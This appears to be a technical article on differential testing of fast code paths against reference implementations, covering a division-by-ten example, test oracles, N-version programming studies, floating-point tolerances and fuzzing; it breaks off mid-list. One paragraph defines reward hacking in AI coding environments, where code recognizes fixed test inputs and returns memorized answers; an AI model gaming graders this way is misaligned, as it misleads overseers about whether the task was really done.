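# Differential testing of fast code paths against a reference implementation

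## Fast paths, reference implementations and the problem of knowing the right answer

In differential testing, a tester looks for bugs by giving the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job and investigating any difference in their results. Much software already contains such a pair, with a fast path that handles some inputs and slower code that handles all of them. The slower code usually came first, and a tester can check the fast path against it.

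### Fast paths and guards

A fast path is code that handles some inputs more quickly than the general code. The general path, or fallback, is the slower code that should handle every valid input. The guard is the condition that determines whether an input takes the fast path.

*PALLAS* (Huang, Allen-Bond and Zhang, 2017) gives an example from the Linux kernel. When a program asks for memory, the kernel checks the size of the request with a single comparison, which is the guard. If the request is for the smallest block, the kernel takes the block from a list that only one processor uses, so it needs no lock (a lock makes other processors wait). For a larger request, it takes the lock and may have to split or merge blocks from other lists.

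The general path alone would give the same results, so the only reason to add a fast path is speed. The gain can be large where the fast path avoids an expensive operation such as integer division. *Converting an Integer to a Decimal String in Under Two Nanoseconds* (Champagne Gareau and Lemire, 2026) reports that on AMD's Zen 5 processors a division may take 11 to 19 clock cycles and a multiplication 3. The textbook way to turn a number into decimal text divides by 10 once for every digit. One of the faster routines the paper describes, itoa_yy, has separate code for numbers of one or two digits, three or four, and so on up to ten, and each piece uses its own constants to replace division with multiplication.

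Adding a fast path creates a new place for bugs. Huang and colleagues studied 65 fast paths in four parts of the Linux kernel and 172 bugs in them; one fast path needed 19 later fixes. They picked bugs with serious consequences, so the count does not measure how often fast paths fail in general, but it does show where the mistakes occur. Thirty of the 172 were in the conditions, including guards, that switch execution from one path to another. Twelve of those thirty produced incorrect results and eleven made the system slower.

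A guard that is too loose admits inputs that the fast path gets wrong, and comparing outputs can expose this. A guard that is too strict sends the general path inputs that the fast path could have handled. This reduces speed but leaves every result correct, so comparing outputs will never reveal it.

### Dividing by ten without dividing

Division by 10 is small enough to work through completely. Let n be an unsigned 32-bit integer, a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Integer division drops the remainder, so 1,234 divided by 10 gives 123. In C, a function with a fast path for this could look as follows:

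```
uint32_t div10(uint32_t n) {
    if (n < 262144)                          /* guard */
        return ((uint64_t)n * 52429) >> 19;  /* fast path */
    return n / 10;                           /* general path */
}
```

The fast path multiplies n by 52,429 and shifts the product right by 19 bits, which divides it by 2^19 (524,288) and rounds down. The product has to be 64 bits wide because a 32-bit product would silently wrap around for n above 81,919.

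The trick works because 52,429/524,288 is very nearly one tenth. Ten times 52,429 is 524,290, which is 2^19 + 2, and therefore

n × 52,429 / 2^19 = n/10 × (1 + 2/2^19) = n/10 + n/2,621,440.

Before rounding down, the fast path's result exceeds n/10 by n/2,621,440. For n = 1,234, it gives about 123.4005 instead of 123.4, and both round down to 123.

The excess makes the result wrong only when it carries the sum up to the next whole number. Numbers ending in 9 leave the least room for it, because n/10 is then just one tenth below the next whole number. The excess reaches one tenth at n = 262,144, but that number ends in 4, so it has six tenths of room and comes out right, as do the next four numbers. The first wrong result is at n = 262,149, where the exact quotient is 26,214.9, the excess is 0.1000019, and the sum is 26,215.0000019. The fast path returns 26,215 instead of 26,214.

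From that point on, the fast path is wrong for every number ending in 9. At 524,288 the numbers ending in 8 begin to fail as well, and from 2,621,440 upward the excess is at least 1 and every answer is too large. Somebody who forgot the guard would notice quickly, but a guard with a slightly wrong limit is harder to notice. "n below 262,144" is safe, and the highest limit that would still be safe is 262,149. "n below 300,000" is a bug because it lets through the numbers ending in 9 from 262,149 to 299,999. These are only 3,786 of more than four billion inputs, so random testing will seldom hit one.

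The same limit follows from a general theorem that Mitsunari and Hoshino (2026), in *Optimization of 32-bit Unsigned Division by Constants on 64-bit Targets*, state for any divisor d. Take a multiplier c and a power of two A, with c·d at least as large as A, and let e = c·d − A be the overshoot. Let M_d be the largest permitted input that leaves the remainder d − 1. Multiplying by c and dividing by A gives the right quotient for every permitted input if

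e × M_d < A.

Here e is 2 and A is 524,288, so M_d must be less than 262,144. If the permitted inputs run up to 262,148, the largest that ends in 9 is 262,139 and the condition holds. Adding 262,149 breaks it, because that number also ends in 9 and is over the limit. Less precise constants work over a smaller range. *Optimizing Integer Division*, a tutorial on the technique, lists the multiplier 6,554 with a shift of 16 bits as safe only up to 16,384.

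Champagne Gareau and Lemire print a short script that raises the shift until the multiplier is accurate enough for a chosen range. For divisor 10 and inputs up to 65,535, it stops at a multiplier of 52,429 and a shift of 19. A programmer who signed as Tom (1996) posted the same pair to a mailing list, in a function that accepts only 16-bit numbers. His function has no guard and needs none, because the input type already keeps values in range. Widening that type to 32 bits without changing the arithmetic would introduce the bug.

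Nobody needs the guarded version on an ordinary processor today. *Division by Invariant Integers using Multiplication* (Granlund and Montgomery, 1994) worked out code sequences for dividing by any nonzero constant, and compilers adopted the method. To divide by 10, a compiler multiplies by 3,435,973,837 and shifts right by 35 bits, as *Multiplying our way out of division* shows from compiled code. Ten times that constant is 2^35 + 2, so the overshoot is 2 again, but the excess in the quotient now reaches one tenth only when the input reaches 2^34. That is larger than any 32-bit number, so the compiler's version is correct for every 32-bit input.

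The line `n / 10` in the general path looks like plain division, but the compiler also turns it into a multiplication and a shift. For about 23% of the divisors that need a multiplier, including 7, the constant takes 33 bits and compilers have used a longer sequence of instructions. Mitsunari and Hoshino shortened that sequence, measured speedups of 1.67 times on an Intel Xeon and 1.98 times on an Apple M4, and got their change into LLVM, the framework that the Clang compiler is built on. Upgrading the compiler can therefore change the general path that a programmer trusts, even if the source code stays the same.

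### What decides that an answer is right

A test consists of an input and a test oracle, which is any means of judging the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. It describes the oracle as a bottleneck because researchers have made much more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on checking the outputs.

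The simplest oracle is a stored answer. A fixed test of `div10` might run it on 1,234 and expect 123. Someone has to work out the expected answer, which is easy here but laborious for the output of a compiler. For some programs it is impossible in advance, because they were written to find an answer nobody had. Fixed tests also depend on what their author believes about the code. A programmer who thinks the fast path is good up to 300,000 will probably test 0, 9, 10, 299,999 and 300,000. That list happens to catch the bug because 299,999 ends in 9. If the guard were "n below 299,999" and the programmer tested 299,998 instead, the tests would miss it.

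A tester can check a fast path without stored answers by comparing it with a second, trusted program, called the reference implementation. Here, the tester picks any n, runs both the fast path and `n / 10`, and checks that the results match. Barr and colleagues class this kind of check as a pseudo-oracle, a term they credit to Davis and Weyuker. They define it as an alternative, independently produced version of the program, perhaps in another programming language.

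Automatic graders for AI models also need an oracle. Developers use coding environments, which are tasks with automatic graders, to teach a model to program by reinforcement learning, which reinforces the attempts that score well. Reward hacking is earning the grader's reward without doing what the task should require, for example by submitting code that recognizes the inputs of a fixed test and returns memorized answers.

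### From back-to-back testing to differential testing

The name differential testing goes back to McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), which describes several years of work on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. "The ugliest problem in testing is evaluating the result of a test," he wrote. To get around it, he generated random C programs, fed each one to several C compilers, and kept the cases where the results differed or where a compiler crashed or ran forever. Usable implementations seldom disagree, so millions of tests leave only a few cases for a person to examine.

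Differential testing turned up new compiler bugs every day that DIGITAL used it. Most were in the compilers that McKeeman had brought in for comparison, so engineers could not tell from a difference alone which compiler was at fault. Csmith, a later generator of random C programs, continued this line of work. DIGITAL's engineers also built small harnesses, closer to the scale of a single fast path, to test one part of a program at a time, such as a new version of `printf`, the C function that formats output.

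Programmers used differential testing before it had that name. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, call it back-to-back testing, cite a 1986 source for that term, and list comparison testing and multiversion testing among the alternatives. Traditionally, separate teams wrote the same program independently and ran the versions against each other. The method takes much less work when the second version already exists, as it does when a programmer changes working code and keeps the old copy, or when a fast path's general path has to stay in the program anyway. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe its use at Google, where the tester runs two versions of a program on the same input.

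Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A comparison can fail to be either.

Differential testing accepts a wrong result when both programs produce the same wrong answer. Vouk and McAllister give three ways this can happen: one version is a copy of the other, the programmers made the same error, or the output has only two possible values. If a function returns only yes or no, two faults that make it wrong on the same input produce the same wrong answer, even if the faults are unrelated. Two wrong answers can differ if the function returns a quotient, because a quotient has many possible values.

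The comparison also rejects correct results when the two programs differ legitimately. A divergence is an input on which the compared implementations disagree, whether or not either has a bug. In C, a common cause is undefined behavior, an operation to which the language gives no meaning, so a compiler may do anything with it. Shifting the 32-bit integer 1 left by 40 places is an example. A compiler that leaves the shift to an Intel processor will typically get 256, because the processor uses only the lowest five bits of the count and so shifts by 8. A compiler that calculates the value in advance may produce 0 instead, and C allows both results.

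McKeeman dealt with this after two compilers disagreed. His system regenerated the test program with a checking function in place of each arithmetic operator, and discarded the test if a check failed. People who prove optimizations correct build the allowance into the comparison by requiring refinement, which means that the new code may show only behaviors that the old code allowed. `div10` needs no such allowance. C defines unsigned multiplication for all operands, the shift of 19 is within the width of the product, and the divisor is never zero, so if the two paths disagree on some n, one of them has returned a wrong quotient.

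## Choosing a reference and deciding what counts as agreement

For `div10`, the tester had little to decide. The general path served as the reference, and two quotients agreed if they were equal. Most fast paths require harder choices, because a tester may have several programs to compare against, each with its own weaknesses, and two correct programs may give different results.

### Where a reference can come from

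A tester can write a naive version that solves the problem in the most obvious way and ignores speed. For division by 10, it could subtract 10 from n until less than 10 is left and count the subtractions. Anyone can check this loop by reading it, and it shares no arithmetic with the multiply-and-shift trick. But it is slow, running 429,496,729 times for the largest 32-bit number. For bigger problems, the naive version becomes large enough to have bugs of its own. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, wrote a Python reference for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and then needed 82 unit tests to check the reference.

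The code from before the optimization can serve as the reference without anyone having to write it, and users already depend on its behavior. But it still has its old bugs. The comparison reports a divergence if the new version fixes one of them, and misses any that the programmer carries over. The old code also goes out of date as soon as somebody deliberately changes the program's behavior.

Some programs let the tester switch the fast path off. The database engine SQLite has a test control that disables chosen optimizations, and its *optfuzz.c* program runs each script once with the optimizer on and once with it off, then prints an error if the outputs are not equivalent. Because the reference is the same program, it never goes out of date, but it shares every bug that the switch does not affect. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which introduced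 Csmith, describes a version of the GCC compiler that, at every optimization level, wrongly evaluated a test of whether 1 is greater than 255. Comparing its optimized code with its unoptimized code would have shown no difference. The bug came from changes that Ubuntu had made, so a comparison with the original GCC would have exposed it.

A reference implementation from another project has different authors and usually different code. Cryptographic libraries suit this kind of comparison because public standards specify the output of most operations. In other fields, two projects may differ where the standard leaves a choice open, and the tester then has to separate those differences from bugs.

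An executable specification defines correct behavior in a form a computer can run. If the people who define a language or file format publish one, a program that differs from it is normally wrong by definition. Few projects have one, though, and running one is often slow. A mistake in the specification also does more damage than a mistake elsewhere, because testers will assume the specification is correct.

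A formally verified implementation comes with a machine-checked proof that it matches its specification. Yang and colleagues tested one, the C compiler CompCert, for about six CPU-years and found none of the optimizer bugs that they had found in every other compiler. They did find wrong results caused by the part that reads the source program, which the proof did not cover at the time. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor also left out a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction, so the compiler produced instructions with numbers too large to encode, which the assembler rejected. A verified reference can therefore still be wrong where its specification is wrong or its proof does not apply, and most fast paths have no verified reference.

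The reference is usually the general path or the old code. Writing a naive version is worth the extra work when the existing code shares much of its logic with the fast path.

### Bugs that both programs share

Shared code can make both programs produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a fast and a slow routine for printing numbers both call the same helper to remove a minus sign. If the helper mishandles −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer, both routines print the same wrong text. Misreading the specification can have the same effect. If a programmer misreads a requirement to round to the nearest whole number as a requirement to round down, and writes both the fast path and a naive version that way, the two will agree on every input.

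Having different people write the two programs helps less than one might expect. The best-known evidence concerns N-version programming, which aims to make systems reliable by running several separately written programs and using the majority's output. Engineers had estimated the reliability of such systems by assuming that the programs fail independently, meaning that if one program fails on an input, another is no more likely to fail on it. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

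For an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a missile program in Pascal from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program reads simulated radar echoes and produces 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which is the decision to launch. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier experiment. Any difference in the 241 results counted as a failure, and so did an exception such as the square root of a negative number.

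Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To see how often they should have failed together by chance, let p_i be the share of inputs on which program i failed. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails on an input, and that exactly one does, are

P_0 = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_27)

P_1 = P_0 × [p_1/(1 − p_1) + … + p_27/(1 − p_27)]

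and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P_0 − P_1. With the observed failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson located involved more than one program. One condition required the programs to test whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson thought that different people probably go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and they did not blame the specification for these mistakes.

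Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Ron and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs, written in Python, Rust and Pascal, passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different languages did not help much. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had each failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

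The most common mistake was again geometrical. One condition tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs computed the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 can contain them all.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve language models, several of them small or already dated. Two programs from the same model failed on the same tests more often than programs from different models, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. The overlap was larger on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Asking one model for both a fast path and its reference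 is therefore risky, because edge cases are where a guard is most likely to be wrong.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated C compilers produce the same wrong output for a program generated by Csmith, a result they contrasted with the 1986 experiment. They hypothesized that most compiler bugs occur while the compiler is working on its intermediate representation, the internal language in which it optimizes a program, and that these languages vary widely between compilers.

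Two differences help reconcile these findings. Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their outputs differed, in which case a direct comparison would have caught the failure. Yang and colleagues looked for identical wrong outputs, which are rarer. The bugs also had different origins. The students and the agents misunderstood a problem that they all had to solve, whereas bugs in a compiler's optimizer arise in mechanisms that its own developers devised.

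Many fast-path bugs, such as a wrong multiplier or a wrong limit in a guard, exist only in the fast path, and almost any separately written reference will expose them. A misunderstanding of the task can appear in every implementation, even when different people write them in different languages. To catch it, the tester needs a check that does not depend on a second implementation. For cryptographic code, the security company Quarkslab recommends checks such as confirming that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original, which can expose a mistake that every library shares. For `div10`, the tester can check that the quotient q of an input n satisfies 10q ≤ n < 10q + 10.

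### What a third implementation adds

At DIGITAL, a disagreement between two compilers did not show which was at fault. With three programs, the tester can suspect the one that disagrees with the other two. Yang and colleagues used this kind of voting and never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong result, though they call the method a heuristic and still checked each failure by hand. A third program can also reveal a bug that the first two share, because its output differs from theirs, but a tester who follows the vote will then suspect the correct program.

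Shared mistakes limit how much voting can help. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three among their 48 programs and counted a group as failing when at least two of its members failed. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this drop came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures made up more than half of the single-program total. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 to 419. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%.

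Two programs are enough if there is a safe response to any disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention railway signals in Sweden that turned red whenever two control programs gave different results. Two are also enough when testing a fast path against a trusted general path, since every disagreement is worth investigating anyway. A third program is most useful when nobody has a strong reason to trust either of the first two.

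### Exact equality and tolerances

Whole numbers and text should usually match the reference exactly, because a looser comparison can miss wrong answers. For example, if the test of `div10` accepted quotients that were one apart, it would miss all 3,786 wrong answers that the guard "n below 300,000" lets through.

Floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions, are more difficult. They keep a limited number of digits, so an addition may have to round, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. In the usual 64-bit format,

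(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A fast path for summing a long list often computes several partial sums at the same time and combines them at the end. Because it adds in a different order from a simple loop, a test for exact equality would raise false alarms. Knight and Leveson knew of this problem from the earlier experiment, in which different orders of computation had made correct programs look faulty, so they gave every student a function that compared numbers to a limited precision.

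The obvious remedy is to accept a small relative difference, such as one part in a billion. This works for the sums above but fails when large numbers cancel:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

Near 10^16, double precision can hold only even whole numbers, so 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16. Adding 10^16, 1 and −10^16 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding 10^16 and −10^16 first gives 1. These results are as far apart as a relative comparison allows, yet neither order of addition is a bug. An absolute tolerance of 1 would accept both results, but it would also accept 1.2 as the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

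A better tolerance depends on the inputs. When a program adds m numbers in any order, rounding changes the result by at most about

(m − 1) × 2^−53 × (|x_1| + … + |x_m|),

so two correct sums can differ by at most about twice as much. For 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, this allows a difference of 2.7 × 10^−16, and the actual one is 1.1 × 10^−16. For the numbers around 10^16 it allows a difference of almost 9. The pair 0 and 1 passes, but so would a fast path that forgot to add the 1. On inputs like these no tolerance can separate the bug from the rounding, so the tester should add inputs that need no rounding. If the inputs are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to less than 2^53, every order of addition gives exactly the same sum, and the tester can insist on equality.

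A tolerance on the output does not help if the program branches on a rounded number. If it checks whether the sum exceeds 0.6, for example, one order of addition gives yes and the other no. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that correct programs can produce completely different outputs in this way, so a vote among them may find no majority. The tester can skip inputs that fall very close to the threshold, but would then miss a fast path that uses "greater than" where it should use "greater than or equal to".

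A limited-precision comparison inside the program can also cause problems. Four of the 27 students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent with unlimited precision, but the cosine changes very little when the angle is near zero. Angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines of 0.9999995 and 0.999998, which both round to 1.0000 at five digits. Knight and Leveson classed this as a fault in the programs, but when Ron and colleagues found agents using two formulas for an angle that disagreed in borderline cases, they attributed the disagreement to an ambiguous specification.

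Even exact equality needs a definition. In floating-point arithmetic, 0 divided by 0 gives the special value "not a number", which does not equal itself, so two programs that both return it will seem to disagree. Zero and minus zero count as equal, although dividing 1 by them gives opposite infinities, so an equality test can miss a lost sign. Comparing the stored bits catches the lost sign, but it reports a false mismatch if the two programs store "not a number" with different bits.

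### Several right answers, errors and side effects

A database query that doesn't specify an order may return its rows in any order, and turning off the optimizer can change that order. Comparing the outputs line by line then produces false alarms. Sorting both outputs first prevents these, but it also hides ordering bugs in queries that do specify an order. Discarding duplicates would hide a row that the fast path returned twice.

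Other problems have several correct answers that no sorting can make equal. Two routes through a city may tie for the shortest, and the memory allocator from the Linux kernel may return any free block that is large enough. Pullum, in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, names multiple correct results as one of the main obstacles to using N-version programming, and Nogueira and colleagues dropped six problems from their study because they had multiple correct results. To keep such a problem, a tester can check that each answer is valid and compare only what must be the same. For routes, the tester checks that the roads exist and connect the right places and then compares the lengths, because comparing lengths alone would accept a nonexistent route of the right length.

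If the reference reports an error, the tester has to decide what the fast path should do. Requiring identical messages flags every difference in wording, while counting any two failures as agreement misses cases where the fast path crashes on an input that the reference rejects cleanly. Comparing the kind of error is usually a reasonable compromise. Quarkslab also lets a program return "not comparable" if it lacks a feature, and the fuzzer then ignores that result. This is necessary when libraries support different features, but the fuzzer could miss a bug if the fast path gives the same answer for a valid input it should accept. The tester can prevent this by deciding which inputs each program must support before running it.

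A function can also return the right value but corrupt other data, such as its input. Csmith's test programs guard against this by printing a checksum of their global variables. The checksum excludes pointers, and a tester comparing memory should exclude them too, because two correct implementations may place the same data at different addresses. Timestamps and leftover temporary values cause similar false alarms. Each implementation also needs its own copy of the input, or the first could change what the second receives.

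### Inputs that the program need not handle

A precondition is a requirement that the caller of a function has to meet. Binary search, which finds an entry by repeatedly halving a list, requires a sorted list. On an unsorted list, it may miss an entry that a simple scan finds, but this difference is not a bug. Nogueira and colleagues first produced extra tests by altering existing ones, but replaced them because altered tests may break the rules of the problem. For the final tests, one AI agent wrote programs that generated inputs, and another checked that the inputs obeyed the rules.

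Excluding too many inputs is just as risky. Quarkslab points to a buffer overflow in OpenSSL that occurred only with RC5 cipher keys longer than 2,040 bits. A tester who tried only standard key lengths would have missed it. If outsiders can send a function invalid inputs, it should at least reject them safely, and a tester can check this even when there is no right answer to compare against.

The tester has to compare the complete function, including its guard, with the reference over all the inputs that callers may pass. Testers can also easily mistake the guard for a precondition and check only the inputs it should accept. In `div10`, checking only values below 262,144 would miss a faulty guard that lets larger values through to the multiplication. Testing the multiplication without the guard causes a different problem. At n = 262,149 its result differs from `n / 10`, but this is a false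 alarm because the guard keeps that value from reaching the multiplication.

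## Generating inputs that expose a wrong fast path

A comparison exposes a bug only if the tester runs an input on which the fast path is wrong. When only a few such inputs exist among billions, how the tester picks inputs can matter more than the number of tests.

### How many tests a rare divergence needs

Suppose the tester draws inputs independently at random, and each draw has probability p of being a divergence. A single test misses with probability 1 − p and N tests all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of finding at least one divergence is

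1 − (1 − p)^N.

With the faulty guard "n below 300,000", `div10` gives 3,786 wrong results. If the tester draws uniformly from all 32-bit numbers, p is 3,786 / 4,294,967,296, or about 8.8 in 10 million. A thousand tests then have only a 0.09% chance of finding the bug, and a 95% chance requires about 3.4 million tests. If the tester draws only from the numbers below 300,000, p rises to 1.26% and 236 tests are enough for a 95% chance.

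The formula also gives a limit on p after N tests have found nothing. Setting (1 − p)^N to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any larger, the tests would have found a divergence at least 95% of the time. Doctors use the same rule to estimate the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had yet, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain. They recommend it for N above 30.

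The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester drew from. A million clean tests on uniformly drawn 32-bit numbers put p below 3 in a million, which is consistent with the faulty guard. But a program that calls `div10` only on numbers around 290,000 would get a wrong answer one time in ten.

### Sampling around guards and type limits

Uniform sampling rarely produces small numbers, since half of all 32-bit numbers are above two billion. A tester who knows nothing about the code can correct for this by first choosing a length from 1 to 32 bits and then drawing a random number of that length. All 3,786 wrong inputs are 19 bits long, so p becomes

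1/32 × 3,786/262,144 = 0.045%,

and about 6,600 tests give a 95% chance of finding the bug. That is some 500 times fewer than uniform sampling needs.

Reading the code allows more precise tests, because the guard shows where behavior changes. Testing only the values just below, at and just above the limit, as programmers often do, can miss a bug in `div10`, since only numbers with certain last digits go wrong. Testing the ten numbers just below the limit always exposes a guard that is too loose, because one of them ends in 9 and the fast path gets that one wrong. This catches even the guard "n below 262,150", which lets through only one input that the fast path gets wrong. Uniform sampling would need almost 13 billion tests for a 95% chance of hitting that input, three times as many as there are 32-bit numbers.

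Useful test inputs also include zero, the data type's largest value, and, for signed types, −1 and the most negative value. It also helps to test inputs at which an intermediate result first overflows, such as n = 81,920 if `div10` did not convert to 64 bits.

Special values find only the bugs that the tester had in mind, so it makes sense to mix them with random ones. Mixing adds little work. If half of the tests come from below 300,000 and half from the full range, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of finding the bug rises from 236 to 474.

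Language models can also look for the limits. *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to go through the specifications of five network protocols section by section and extract every sentence that restricts the input. The model then wrote tests that only just satisfied or only just violated each restriction. Comparing the results across 38 implementations led to 42 reports, of which developers have acknowledged 26 as bugs and fixed 18. In one case, the web server h2o responded to a request containing an encoded null byte by redirecting the client to an equivalent address, which could cause a redirect loop.

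Without the separate extraction step, the model received the whole HTTP document at once and wrote tests directly. These tests exposed 13 disagreements, compared with 297 for the full procedure. Counting disagreements overstates the number of bugs, though. For the mail protocol SMTP, 526 of 630 tests produced a disagreement, and only a small fraction became bug reports. To test fast paths, the model would have to extract the guards from the source code, because a limit such as 262,144 doesn't appear in any specification.

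### Trying every input

If the tester can run every input, there is no need to sample randomly or estimate p. A computer that makes a billion comparisons per second would finish all 32-bit inputs of `div10` in 4.3 seconds, and one a hundred times slower would need seven minutes. The result holds only for the compiled program tested, so a new compiler version or different settings would require another run.

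Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as the input grows. At a billion comparisons per second, testing every value of one 32-bit argument, or every combination of two 16-bit arguments, takes less than five seconds, but two 32-bit arguments would take more than 580 years. The guard can reduce the number of inputs to test. If the reference is the program's own general path, only inputs that take the fast path can produce different results, because all others run the same code in both versions. A fast path that accepts two 32-bit arguments only when both are below 4,096 has 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test exhaustively. The tester should take this range from the guard in the code, because a range recalled from memory would leave out the extra inputs that an overly loose guard accepts.

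A tester can try every short list or string. If each entry is one of four values, there are only 1,365 lists of up to five entries, and these include the empty list, lists with duplicates and every possible order. But if a sorting routine uses its fast path only for lists of 16 or more entries, none of these lists will reach it.

### Generators for structured inputs

Many programs reject random bytes immediately. A file reader will usually stop at the header, so comparing two readers on random bytes shows only that both reject invalid input. To test the code that runs after such checks, the tester writes a generator, a program that turns random choices into valid inputs. Property-based testing libraries such as Hypothesis for Python supply generators for numbers, text and lists, which the tester combines into generators for more complex inputs. The tester then states a property that should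 hold for every input, which for a fast path is that its result agrees with the reference.

A generator should vary the properties of the input that change how the code handles it. *WFDB-x* (2026), which reimplements a package for physiological signals in seven languages, used a generator that produced recordings in every storage format, including some with time-shifted signals and some whose segments were empty or unreadable. For each recording, the test program picked a tool and its options at random. Comparing the results with those of the original C programs exposed errors in the new versions, as well as integer overflows and reads of uninitialized memory in the C code.

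Writing a good generator takes work, so *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) has a language model write it. For binary search, the model wrote a generator that produces a sorted list and picks the number to search for either from the list or at random. A number picked only at random would rarely be in the list. DIFUZZI runs each generator on 100 random byte strings and checks that the reference program finishes normally on the resulting inputs. If a check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. DIFUZZI then compares the two programs on 1,000 different inputs by default.

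Dristi and Dwyer tested this on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, using the benchmarks' own tests to determine which pairs differed. DIFUZZI detected every differing pair in which one program was a copy of the other with a single edit, and 92% of those in which a person or a language model had written the second program separately. Only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference program fail, but this is limited evidence that the inputs were valid, because a binary search also finishes normally on an unsorted list. The generator for binary search also never produces lists with duplicates, so it misses bugs that appear only when a list contains them.

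### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer finds inputs that reach new parts of a program without needing a description of the input format. It starts from a few example inputs, called seeds, and changes one at random, for instance by flipping a bit or inserting a byte. It then runs the program on the changed input and records which parts of the code were reached. If any of them are new, the fuzzer keeps the input to change further; otherwise, it discards the input.

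Coverage feedback helps most when a guard is hard to satisfy. Suppose a fast path accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte marker. Four random bytes match it on average once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input. Finding each byte then takes about 256 random tries at that position, or roughly a thousand for all four.

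Asymmetric Research's *Finding Fractures* describes a fuzzer that runs two JSON libraries on the same input and reports any input that only one accepts. After about 13,000 runs, it found a number with an exponent of 2,322. The testers considered this difference uninteresting and set the harness to ignore it. After about 56,000 runs, the fuzzer found a file in which a mutation had turned a line break into a vertical tab, which only the less strict library accepted between values. The harness did not compare the parsed data, so it would have missed a file that both libraries accepted but interpreted differently.

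Coverage is of little help in choosing inputs for `div10`. The inputs 5 and 500,000 together run every line, so no further input can reach new code. With the guard at 300,000, the number 262,149 takes the same path as 1,234, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would not favor it.

The 3/N rule does not strictly apply to these fuzzers either, because each input depends on earlier ones. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that the next input will take a path no earlier input took, and treating this as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new vulnerability. In one campaign, the estimate was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. This limit is useful only if every bug has its own path. In `div10`, the chance of a new path falls to zero after two well-chosen inputs, even if the guard is wrong.

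### NEZHA and guidance by differences

An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer searches for inputs that reach new code in each program, but it doesn't compare the programs' behavior. *NEZHA*, by Petsios, Tang and colleagues, presents a fuzzer that keeps any input that produces a new combination of behaviors across the programs.

Two programs that check a version number illustrate the idea. Program A rejects odd numbers with the error code −1, then rejects anything outside 1 to 7 with −2. Program B first rejects anything outside 3 to 7 with −2, then rejects odd numbers with −1. Both return 0 if they accept the number. The only number that one accepts and the other rejects is 2. The seeds are 7, 0 and 1.

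| Input | A returns | B returns | Reaches new code | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | yes | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | yes | yes |

An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs 7 and 0 but discards 1, because 1 runs only code that earlier inputs have reached. NEZHA keeps 1 because no earlier input made A return −1 and B return −2. Adding 1 to that input gives 2, which exposes the disagreement.

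NEZHA repeats a cycle for as long as the tester wants. It picks one of its saved inputs at random, mutates it, runs every program on the result, and saves the mutated input if the combination is new. It also reports a discrepancy if at least one program accepts the mutated input and at least one rejects it.

The tester can choose among three ways to describe a combination:

- **Outputs:** the return value of each program. This needs no access to the programs' code.
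- **Fine paths:** the set of jumps between blocks of code that each program made, ignoring repeats.
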